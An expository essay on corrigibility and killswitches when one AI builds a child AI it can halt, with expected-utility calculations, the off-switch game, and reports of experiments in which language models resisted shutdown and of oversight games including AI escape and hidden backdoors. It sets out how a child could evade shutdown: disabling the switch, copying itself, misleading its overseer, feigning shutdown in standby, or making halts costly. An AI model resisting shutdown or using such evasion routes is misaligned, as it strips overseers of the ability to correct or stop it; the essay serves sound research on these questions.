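# How one AI can build another that it can override, and when the design is coherent

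## What it means for one AI to build a killswitch into another

An AI that can write software can write another AI. Suppose one writes an AI to run a factory. The new AI orders materials, schedules the machines and deals with suppliers, and it plans well enough to do this without supervision. The AI that wrote it keeps a killswitch, which is a command that halts the new AI. Human designers have asked for years whether such a switch is worth its drawbacks and whether the machine it halts will tamper with it. Here the designer is also an AI, and it may misjudge, change for the worse, or have been flawed from the start.

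The AI that writes the program is the *parent*, and the program is its *child*. Any AIs that the child writes, directly or through other AIs, are its *descendants*. An *override* is any command that replaces the child's decision with the parent's, and to *press* it is to use it. A *killswitch*, or *stop-only switch*, can only halt the child. A *full override* can also redirect or rewrite the child, for instance by changing what the factory makes or by editing the program's goal. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats halting as a special case of full override. It models an AI with a button that swaps one goal for another, and the AI halts if the second goal is a clean shutdown.

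Formal work on such switches mostly treats an AI as a maximiser of *expected utility*. The agent assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds the products, and takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parent believes the child has a one in ten chance of being flawed. A sound child is worth 10 to the parent, a flawed one −50, and a halted one 0. Running the child without a switch then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This doesn't require the AI to have feelings. As the philosopher Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem*, talk of what an artificial agent knows or wants can mean simply that it acts as if it knew or wanted it.

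An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating those who correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion, which requires more than obedience. Suppose the line between the parent and the factory program develops a fault. An obedient program halts whenever the signal gets through, but a corrigible one also repairs the line, or at least reports the fault, and does not talk the parent out of pressing the killswitch.

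### Why a child has reason to avoid the switch

Many machines have an off switch and do nothing to resist its use. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no knowledge that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them, so its goals don't affect whether it halts. But a factory program that can plan could avoid shutdown by disabling the code behind the switch, copying itself to another server, misleading the parent about how the factory is doing, or handing the work to a new program that has no switch.

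An AI can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no instinct of self-preservation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that maximises expected utility cannot achieve its objective, whatever it is, once someone has switched it off. Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

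The child's incentive to disable the switch depends on how often it expects the parent to press it. Suppose a child scores finishing its run at 10 and being halted at 0, and the parent mistakenly halts a sound child one time in twenty. The switch then lowers the sound child's expected score by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the child would give up as much as 0.5 points to remove it. A flawed child may also score finishing at 10, since it measures by its own goal. If the parent halts flawed children eight times in ten, the switch lowers this child's expected score by 0.8 × 10 = 8. Provided that each child knows how likely it is to be halted, the incentive is therefore sixteen times as strong for the flawed child, which is the one the parent installed the switch to stop.

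A full override gives the child a further reason to resist. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines an AI that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. This AI has reason to keep its goal, even though it doesn't value the goal for its own sake, because more cubes will exist if it keeps caring about them. Soares and colleagues observe that even an agent that learns its makers meant to give it a different goal will, by default, rate the change poorly, because it judges the change by the goal it has.

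The argument has exceptions. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* discusses an AI whose primary goal is its own shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person holding it is perfectly rational. An agent with suitable doubts about its objective, however, can have reason to leave the switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but it also accepts that the argument assumes an agent that regards the goal as settled.

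Thorstad (2026) raises a broader objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many goals, including respect for the preferences of others. The fact that survival helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the goals as a whole, which depends on what they are and how the agent weighs them. A factory program that values both output and the parent's verdict might lose less by halting than by defying the parent.

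This objection carries more weight when a parent picks the goals on purpose. The claim about almost any goal then serves as a warning about what the parent will get if it writes a goal without considering the switch. This should reassure the parent only to the extent that it can control exactly what the child values. If it produces the child by a long process of automated trial and error, as people now produce their most capable systems, it may have little idea what the child values. Thornley makes the same point about human engineers.

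Experiments offer some narrow evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time and fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once told how to shut themselves down. Thorstad stresses that nothing harmful was at stake and that this was a single task. Newer models have since replaced these, and the order came from people, not from another AI. Still, an instruction to finish a job was enough to produce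 resistance even though the prompt gave no goal of survival, and a clear order usually removed it.

### The requirements of 2015

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements for its goal. Their button belongs to human programmers. With the parent in the programmers' place, the requirements come to this:

1. The goal gives the child reason to halt when the parent presses.
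2. It gives the child no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the child no reason to press the switch itself or to bring a press about.
4. It gives the child reason to build descendants only insofar as they too obey the command to halt.
5. Otherwise the child pursues the goal that the parent first wrote for it.

Even "halt" needs a definition. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal reaches it in the middle of a building project. It might drop control of its heavy machinery at once, which could endanger anyone nearby, or it might take down what it has started, which would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, assumes that a halt also covers the AI's tools and children.

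The ban on the child trying to get its switch pressed guards against a less obvious failure. If being halted scores better than running by the child's own goal, the child gains by getting itself halted, and if it cannot reach the switch, it may do damage until the parent presses it. Thornley keeps this ban in his version of the problem, which is narrower than the 2015 one and leaves out repair, rewriting and successors. Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe does nothing wrong by encouraging its own shutdown. He has a point, since a parent should want a child that notices its own flaw and asks to be halted. But it is hard to build such a child without also getting one that creates a flaw in order to ask.

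One AI's control over another enters this literature through the requirement on successors. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that begins a construction project and writes the software for all the heavy machinery. The agent must decide whether to make the machines obey the button, and under the goal that the paper studies most closely, it would put no effort into doing so. Later work has kept the requirement under other names. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls it "corrigible progeny", and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has corrigibility pass down recursively to "secondary agents", meaning every agent that descends from the first. In all three works, the command comes from the people at the top of the chain. If an agent also holds its own switch over the agent it builds, the built agent may have to obey both the people and its builder.

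Soares and colleagues also noticed that requiring an agent to make its successors obedient conflicts with requiring it to otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Making every descendant obey takes time and computing power that the agent could use for that goal. But an agent that put obedience above everything else would be no better, because it might devote its resources to repeatedly checking that it could still halt.

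In 2015 they knew of no goal that met all five requirements. Nayebi claimed the first complete formal solution at a workshop in January 2026, but *The Veto Variable*, from September 2026, still cites the 2015 paper for the view that stable indifference to correction is an unsolved design problem. These statements need not conflict, because Nayebi's agent is not indifferent to correction. Nayebi ranks deference above the task and proves the result within a particular game.

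### Three senses of "coherent"

The question of whether such a design is coherent may be only about the child's choices. In this sense, an agent is coherent if no series of trades, each acceptable to it, leads it to a sure loss. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each swap, is not coherent, because it can keep trading in a circle until it has nothing left.

Designs for corrigible agents can fail here. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post, aims to make an AI's "child-agents", and their own child-agents, respect the shutdown button. It builds the AI from two parts, each with a veto. One part plans as if the button will certainly not be pressed, the other as if it certainly will, and neither treats the button as something that events can influence. A commenter replied that such an AI will bet strongly that the state of the button has nothing to do with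 whether the human presses it, and will lose money to any agent that knows better. The author answered that this need not be fatal, since we should expect corrigible agents to be inefficient in at least some ways, but wanted to avoid the loss if possible.

The question may instead be about incentives, in which case a design is coherent if the parent has reason to install the switch and the child has reason to leave it working. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility is safe from bad trades but may still disable the switch, as the arithmetic above showed, so a design can have one kind of coherence and lack the other. Soares and colleagues would insist that the child have no wish to resist in the first place, because they think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers but cannot. They compare adding penalties for resistance to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster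 that burns the bread.

An arrangement that suits both AIs when the parent builds it may not suit them later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an AI that is "dynamically consistent and reflectively stable". Such an AI, given access to its own code, keeps the code that the button activates, and any AI it designs respects the button too. Suppose a designer balances two goals so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. After a setback, the AI expects less from its work and so has a reason to want the button pressed. Soares and colleagues give the opposite case, in which the agent wins a lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown. A large order could give the factory program the same reason.

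From here on, we call a design *coherent* if parent and child each have reason to keep the switch, and continue to have reason to keep it as they learn and modify themselves. We use a separate term for safety from bad trades.

### What changes when an AI holds the switch

Most of this theory assumes that a person controls the button, and some of its results do not carry over to an AI parent. One difference is that the parent writes the child's goals and may also write its beliefs, including its belief about how often the parent presses the button by mistake. This allows designs that depend on the child believing something false, such as that the button will certainly never be pressed. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* doubts that such false beliefs are easy to maintain and suspects that they would distort the agent's other beliefs. A child that learns from running a factory,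 for example, would have many chances to discover that such a belief is false.

The parent may also give the child the same goal it has. Then the two disagree only about facts, and a well-judged use of the killswitch serves their shared goal. But if that goal is mistaken, the child inherits the mistake, and the parent has no reason to use the killswitch because it judges the child by the same goal. A human in control of the killswitch might catch the mistake that both AIs would miss.

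The parent need not be more capable than the child. The family terms can mislead here, because *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton's proposal casts the machine as the mother, while the paper itself studies the machine's earlier upbringing. The paper lists iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation as the closest related work. Both study how far a weaker supervisor's judgement carries into a stronger learner. With a killswitch, the parent's weakness matters when it decides to press the switch. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which a human gives imperfect orders, and an agent that infers and acts on the human's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows the orders literally. Likewise, a child more capable than its parent may be right to think that it can serve the parent's preferences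 better by overriding the parent's order than by obeying it.

Finally, the parent may have its own switch, controlled by people. If they halt the parent and the child keeps running, no one is left to operate the child's switch. If halting the parent also halts its children, the factory stops because of a fault elsewhere. The 2015 requirements are written for a single button and do not specify which command prevails when the people want the factory to run and the parent has told it to halt.

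## When the parent gains by building in an override

A stop-only switch takes effort to build and maintain, and the parent will sometimes use it to halt a child that was working properly. In return, the parent can halt some children that would have done damage.

The child is flawed with probability e. A sound child is worth V to the parent, a flawed one −L, and a halted one 0. The parent presses the switch on a flawed child with probability d and on a sound one with probability f. Having the switch reduces the parent's payoff by c. For now, we assume that the child always halts when the parent presses the switch, and that the press comes before the damage.

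Without a switch, the child's expected value to the parent is (1 − e)V − eL. With a switch, the parent gets V only if it leaves a sound child running and loses L only if it misses a flawed one, so the expected value is (1 − e)(1 − f)V − e(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the parent's gain:

e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·V − c

The first term is the damage the switch prevents. The parent saves L only when the child is flawed and the parent presses the switch. The second is the value the parent loses by halting sound children. The third is the loss from building in the switch, which the parent incurs whether or not it ever presses it.

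The invented numbers are the same as before: e = 0.1, V = 10, L = 50, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. Including the switch lowers the parent's payoff by 0.2. The table shows the four possible outcomes.

| Child | Parent | Probability | Value without a switch | Value with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Leaves it running | 0.855 | 10 | 10 |
| Sound | Presses by mistake | 0.045 | 10 | 0 |
| Flawed | Presses | 0.08 | −50 | 0 |
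| Flawed | Misses the flaw | 0.02 | −50 | −50 |

The switch raises the child's value from 4 to 7.55, or to 7.35 after subtracting 0.2 for the switch itself. The formula gives the same gain, 4 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 3.35. With no such deduction and a parent that never erred, the child would be worth 9, so this switch achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement.

The switch also makes riskier children worth building. Without it, the parent should build the child only if the chance of a flaw is below one in six, but the switch raises that limit to about 48%. Between those limits, the formula overstates the gain from the switch, because a parent without one would not build the child and would get 0 instead of a loss.

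### When the gain vanishes

The switch is useless to a parent that can't tell flawed children from sound ones. Suppose the parent presses it for half of all children, chosen at random. It saves 2.5 by halting flawed ones, loses 4.5 by halting sound ones, and loses another 0.2 to the switch itself, which leaves it 2.2 worse off. No other rate makes the switch worthwhile, because the average child is worth 4 and each random halt loses that much on average.

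The parent also gains nothing if it knows that the child is sound. The first term is then zero, and the switch leaves the parent worse off by 0.7, mostly through mistaken presses. With the other numbers unchanged, the parent gains from the switch only if the chance of a flaw is above about 1.7%. If that chance stays at one in ten, the parent has to catch at least 13% of flawed children to break even. If its catch rate is also unchanged, it can halt up to 42% of sound children and still break even.

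But the parent has to make this calculation with its own estimate of e, so an overconfident parent is likely to leave out a switch it would have gained from. If it puts the chance of a flaw at 1% when the true figure is 10%, it will calculate that adding the switch would lose about 0.3, leave the switch out, and give up a gain of 3.35.

### Why the parent cannot simply prove the child safe

If the parent could prove that the child was sound, it wouldn't need an override. It may be able to do this for a simple child. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that programmers could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They think verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war would be a different problem altogether.

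A parent cannot work out in advance everything that a smarter child will do. If it could, the child would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning under this limit *Vingean reflection*. The parent so has to reason about the child more abstractly. An online explainer, *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

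Likewise, the formula above doesn't predict what the child will do. It only sorts children into two kinds, sound and flawed. This is crude, but a parent that calculates expected utility in the usual way would have to predict the child's actions first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticizes the standard framework for this requirement in its summary of a later report by the same two researchers.

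The parent could instead try to prove something abstract, such as that the child takes an action only after proving it safe, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle. Suppose that parent and child reason in the same formal system, and that the parent can prove in that system that whatever the child proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. So a parent whose reasoning is consistent cannot trust the child's proofs in this general way, and checking each proof separately would defeat the purpose of delegating.

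Logicians have found ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. A forum post on the open problems, also called *Vingean Reflection*, describes an endless line of slightly different agents in which each can trust its successor. Because each agent is sure that a later one will achieve the goal, it may put off the goal forever. A repaired version avoids this, but both versions require the agent to keep rewriting itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes that the second agent should only think and leave the acting to the first. This would give a parent something close to an override of its child, since nothing happens in the factory until the parent acts on the child's advice.

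The obstacle may matter less to an agent that doesn't demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents who reason in probabilities, and sketches some first positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead avoids the obstacle with a logic for agents who need strong evidence for what they believe and don't always know whether they know something. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many such obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics, so avoiding them depends on the details. Still, a parent that puts the chance of a flaw at one in ten already accepts uncertainty, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from building the child.

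A second limit applies to any automatic check, whatever logic it uses. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that must always decide whether to accept a proposed new program. The paper proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Randomizing the gate doesn't remove the limit, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. An AI parent that vets its children by a fixed procedure is a gate of this kind.

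The result is close to a classical theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not rule out safe children. A parent can avoid accepting a bad child if it is willing to reject some good ones. Amin suggests in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a system that modifies itself should accept only modifications that carry proofs, which makes it possible to prove some properties of the whole system. The parent might require a proof of a narrow property, such as that the child never writes to the memory that holds the switch, but this would not show that the child runs the factory well.

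The parent could also test a fixed number of candidates, each for a fixed time. Moser and colleagues show that it can then reliably find an improvement in test score if there is one. But the test score can differ from the parent's real aim, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. Testing can therefore reduce e, perhaps by a lot, but a parent whose only evidence is that its children keep passing isn't justified in setting e to zero.

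### What has to be true when the parent presses

The formula assumed that the child obeys and that halting it does no harm. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) state these assumptions more exactly for a human overseer and an AI. They imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking. A user who wants to leave may fail because the chatbot talks them out of it, or because it opens a new window after they close the first. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions: obedience, vigilance and caution. These conditions also apply when the overseer is an AI parent.

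*Obedience* means that the child halts whenever the parent tells it to. Carey and Everitt require this even in situations where the parent would never give the order. A child that has never disobeyed may still fall short of this standard, because it may never have been told to stop at an awkward moment. Whether a child has reason to obey is a separate calculation, but disobedience would reduce the parent's gain from the off switch. If flawed children ignore half of all presses and sound ones obey them all, the gain falls from 3.35 to 1.35. If flawed children ignore every press, the switch halts only sound ones and the parent loses 0.65.

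Testing the switch beforehand does not guarantee that it will work in use. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a similar one. They prove that an agent that pursues a known reward almost perfectly will do so, within a bounded delay, if the new setting gives it no way to "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave again. If the new setting does allow this, even an arbitrarily small change to the setting can produce an agent that never shuts down. For example, a factory program might halt properly in every test, but if the real factory differs only in having a standby mode, the program might go into standby and resume once the parent stops looking.

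*Vigilance* means that the parent presses whenever, on the information it has, it would do better to halt the child. The agent must not undermine this by threats, deception or silence. Vigilance doesn't require the parent to have enough information to catch every flawed child. Suppose the parent in the running example has a single alarm and presses when it goes off. When the alarm sounds, the child is flawed with probability 64%, and leaving it running would make the parent worse off by 28.4 on average. When the alarm is silent, the child is worth about 8.6, so the parent does better to leave it running. The parent is therefore vigilant, even though it misses one flawed child in five.

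*Caution* means that halting the child does no net harm on average. Carey and Everitt add it because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that its overseer never dares to halt it. A factory program might do this by letting a furnace overheat whenever the program stops. In the running example, the parent presses the switch on 12.5% of all children, so each unit of harm from a halt reduces the gain by 0.125. If halting the factory does 10 units of harm, the gain falls to 2.1. If it does more than 26.8, the parent is better off without the switch.

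Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value to its overseer of at least zero. This guarantees safety but does not show that the switch was worth building. A parent that halts every child immediately is vigilant by their definition and gets 0, but in the running example it could have had 4 without a switch.

A parent could instead build a child that works out for itself when to halt. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot like this, which might manipulate the user, find out in the process what the user really wants, and then do it regardless of the user's instruction. This serves the user well as long as the chatbot has correctly understood what the user values, but it obstructs a user who simply wants to be obeyed. They show that only an agent that obeys its overseer and keeps the overseer vigilant remains acceptable through every change in the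 overseer's values that leaves the overseer vigilant. A parent that expects to revise its plans for the factory therefore has a reason to prefer a child that obeys.

Carey and Everitt admit that vigilance and caution are hard to program, because both refer to what the human really values. Anyone who could write that down could give it to the AI as its goal and would need a switch much less. An AI parent may be better placed to write down what it values, since it may be able to read its goal from its own code. It would still have a use for the switch, because the child can be wrong about the facts.

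### When the child outgrows the parent

The parent's ability to notice trouble, d, is likely to fall as the child becomes more capable than the parent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the size of this drop. They had language models play each other in four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, the Houdini. They rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, then compared those ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

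They estimated from the results how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability. A chess player with that lead should win about ten games in eleven. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which the Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and assume the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who benefits from general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
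|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The Guard | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in Debate, the highest of the four games, is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception between stronger and weaker models, reports the 2025 results as success rates that fall "below 52%". This is true, but it omits that the rates in the other three games fell to between 9% and 14%.

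These figures are not estimates of d, since winning a game of Mafia differs from halting a flawed child. But if a parent did only as well as the Guards in Backdoor Code, catching 10% of flawed children with the same 5% false-alarm rate, the switch would leave it worse off by 0.15. A parent that judged children as the Guards judged debates would do worse still, even though the Guards scored higher in debates. It would halt about 52% of flawed children but also 48% of sound ones, and lose almost 2.

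A more capable child may also do more damage if it is flawed. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models were no better at disguising a working backdoor, but won more often because more of their backdoors worked. If L rises to 500 while d falls to 0.1, the gain from the switch rises to 4.35, because even an occasional catch prevents a large loss. But the child is then worth −41 without the switch and about −37 with it, so the parent should not build the child at all. A large gain from a switch can therefore be a sign that the child is too dangerous to build.

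The experiments have clear limits. The models played roles that the researchers assigned, newer models have since replaced them, and another model decided who won in Wargames. The study also treats the steps in a chain of overseers as independent, although a mistake early in the chain could easily lead to more.

A parent cannot count on being a good monitor just because it is a capable AI. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors and found that they fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score. It found no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, though with only nine models it could have detected only a large one. Telling the models what to compare removed much of the shortfall, which is mildly encouraging for a parent, since it wrote the child and so may know what to compare.

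### An AI that imagines building an AI

Under the formula, any parent that doubts its own work has a reason to want control over its child, provided that it can tell when something has gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, hoped to make use of that reason. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, describes a thought experiment in which an AI imagines building a sub-AI while prone to various errors, and asks how it would want the sub-AI to behave in those cases. The hope is that the AI would learn rules of thumb that also describe how people want it to behave, for instance when it suddenly becomes more capable or considers deceiving its programmers.

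This rests on a guess that corrigibility has a simple core. Human values are complicated, and an AI that had to learn all of them before it could defer to people might never finish. But the wish to correct one's own mistakes does not seem to depend on human values in particular. Arbital suggests that the core might be the same if aliens were building the AI, or "if an AI were trying to build another AI".

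Ordinary uncertainty about the goal would not be enough. An AI that is unsure what its programmers want may average over the possibilities and do whatever scores best. If it believes the answer is in the programmers' heads, it may take the programmers apart to find out, and then act on what it finds. Arbital calls for an agent that thinks its own reasoning may be wrong in ways it can't list, including its reasoning about what the programmers would say, and therefore lets them inspect it and intervene. A parent would want the same of a factory program, which should not treat the parent's objections as just another quantity to predict.

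Wentworth and Lorell propose in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* that, apart from wanting the sub-AI to halt on command, the parent would want it to be a good tool. When people make plans, they leave gaps to fill in later, such as how to fix a picture to the wall, and a tool is something that fills many gaps of the same kind. A good tool does this without disturbing the rest of the plan. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back may turn screws well, but it could set a wooden house on fire. A good tool also lets its user see what is happening and change course. For example, someone using a good drill can feel when the screw has gone in far enough and stop.

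Running the factory is one unfilled part of the parent's larger plan. The parent wants the child to schedule the machines without buying up every supplier in the region to secure steel. It also wants reports it can follow and a chance to intervene before an order becomes final. On this view, the killswitch is one instance of the control the parent wants over all of the child's work. The parent must also decide for itself what the factory is for. Wentworth and Lorell hold that a corrigible system cannot take on a task that its user is confused about, and so cannot simply "solve alignment" on request.

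They do not define what counts as a side effect, or as visible or correctable, and they do not know whether these properties together are sufficient. One commenter objects to the comparison with tools because people may want a corrigible AI to make sweeping changes that no tool would make, and because some AIs that resemble tools may be hard to correct. Another would permit any side effect that the operators know about and have approved, but has no general answer to how the AI should get approval for its way of asking for approval.

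Wentworth and Lorell want to define a tool's side effects by the way people typically divide up their problems, but an AI parent that uses its child as a tool may divide up its problems differently. A child that drains a river to cool the factory could be an excellent tool by the standards of a parent whose plans do not involve the river.

The same difficulty affects the thought experiment as a whole. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to learn from its wishes about the sub-AI how it should behave towards people. But a parent can want control over its child and refuse to let people control the parent without contradicting itself, because the same goal can support both attitudes. If the AI that wants only titanium cubes builds a mining program that might be flawed, it has good reason to install a switch, because a flawed program means fewer cubes. It has no such reason to accept a switch in human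 hands, because people would use it to stop the AI from making cubes.

The inference fails because the term e·d·L is a benefit only to someone who bears the loss L. The parent bears that loss when the child goes wrong, but when the parent goes wrong by human standards, people bear it, and the parent may not regard it as a loss at all. The better people are at noticing that the parent's goal is wrong, the worse their switch is for the parent by its own standards. Carey and Everitt's definition also depends on who bears the role of overseer, since an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular one. A child could therefore meet all three conditions with respect to its parent and none with respect to the people who built the parent.

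The inference is much stronger if the parent shares the people's goal and doubts only its own grasp of the facts. It then bears the same losses they do, so if they can catch its mistakes, it gains from their switch just as it gains from its own switch over the child. The inference would also hold if the parent thought its own goal might be mistaken and wanted people to correct it. But the thought experiment was meant to produce this attitude, so a designer cannot assume it at the start.

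Yudkowsky proposes training the AI on what it learns from the exercise, so the inference need not be logically valid. The AI might learn a general habit of deference this way, or it might learn only that its own sub-AIs should defer to it. Tests involving only the AI and its sub-AIs could not distinguish the two. Arbital similarly expresses unease about relying on the idea, because it is hard to see how anyone could test whether such a habit would survive a large increase in the AI's capability. It proposes keeping a separate suspend button in any case, with the general habit as a second line of defence.

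## When the child has reason to obey the override

In the running example, the switch gains the parent 3.35, but only if the child halts when the parent presses it. The parent could try to build a child that halts whether or not it agrees with the order. Or a child that reasons about the order might choose to halt, because a press is evidence that something is wrong.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this hope as a short game between a human and a robot. Here the parent plays the human and the child plays the robot. The child moves first and is considering one action, such as running the factory. It can act immediately and bypass the parent, for instance by disabling the switch. It can stop, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the parent to either press the switch or let it go ahead. The child wants whatever is best for the parent but doesn't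 know whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the parent never errs, so it lets the child go ahead when the action is good and presses when it is bad. Waiting is then never worse for the child than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better whenever the child thinks the action could turn out either way, even if it is almost certain the action is good. With a perfect parent, the child in the running example would expect 9 from waiting and 4 from acting, a gain of 5. If the chance of a flaw were only one in a thousand, it would still gain 0.05 by waiting.

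But the child has reason to wait only if it treats the press as evidence about the action's value. If presses came at random, waiting would give the child only a fraction of that value, and either acting or stopping would do at least as well.

In the original game, the robot is unsure what the human wants. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 restatement of the model, the human knows exactly what the action is worth, and the robot can only guess. If an AI parent has copied its own goal into the child, the child has no doubt about what the parent wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that even a robot that knew the human's goal exactly could lack some fact about the world, and so choose a plan the human knows is disastrous. For the factory program, the missing fact is whether the program itself is sound.

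### What a press tells the child

If the child knows all the numbers in the running example and values outcomes as the parent does, it infers the same thing from a press as the parent does from its alarm. The chance of a flaw rises from 0.10 to 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 0.64, and the expected value of continuing is 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 50 = −28.4, so the child should halt.

If the parent doesn't press, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.3% and running is worth about 8.63. Before the child knows whether the parent will press, it expects 0.875 × 8.63 = 7.55 from waiting, against 4 from acting on its own. So it also has reason to leave the switch working.

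This agreement between the two AIs isn't an accident of the numbers. Suppose that parent and child put the same value U on letting the child run, and agree on every probability, including how often the parent presses in each case. The switch changes the outcome only when the parent presses, and then it replaces U with 0. On average it therefore gains the parent the probability of a press times the average of −U in those cases, minus the cost c. A child that has just received a press compares 0 with the average of U in the same cases, so obeying gains it the average of −U. This gives

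parent's gain from the switch = P(press) × child's gain from obeying − c

In the running example this is 0.125 × 28.4 − 0.2 = 3.35, the same figure as in the parent's calculation. If c is ignored, the child gains from obeying exactly when the parent gains from installing the switch. With only two kinds of child, both conditions reduce to e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·V.

A parent that is sure the child shares its goals and beliefs does not need to reward it for obeying. The cost c makes only a small difference. If c consists of memory and computing power, the child could recover at most 0.2 by dismantling the switch, but would lose 3.55.

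### How reliable the parent has to be

A press is weaker evidence of a flaw if the parent often presses by mistake. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in ten and varies the parent's reliability. The last column compares a child that waits, and halts if the parent presses, with one that acts at once.

| Presses on flawed children | Presses on sound children | Chance of a flaw after a press | Value of going on after a press | Child's gain from waiting |
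|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | −28.4 | 3.55 |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | −8.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 40% | 18% | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 4 | −2 |

The child should obey as long as the parent is at least 1.8 times as likely to use the override on a flawed child as on a sound one. A healthy parent is sixteen times as likely, so it can become much worse at telling flawed children from sound ones before a well-informed child has reason to ignore the override.

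Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not tell a fault from a normal turn. They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

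σ² × R − |μ| × C

where R measures how steeply the human's willingness to let the action go ahead rises with its value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the presses were random. The first is what it gains because they are not, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

The paper's plots assume a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The parent in the running example errs because its alarm is imperfect, so it can make rare but serious mistakes. A noisily rational parent that missed one flawed child in five with 50 at stake would have to be so noisy that it also halted 43% of sound children, and the child would gain only about 0.1 by waiting.

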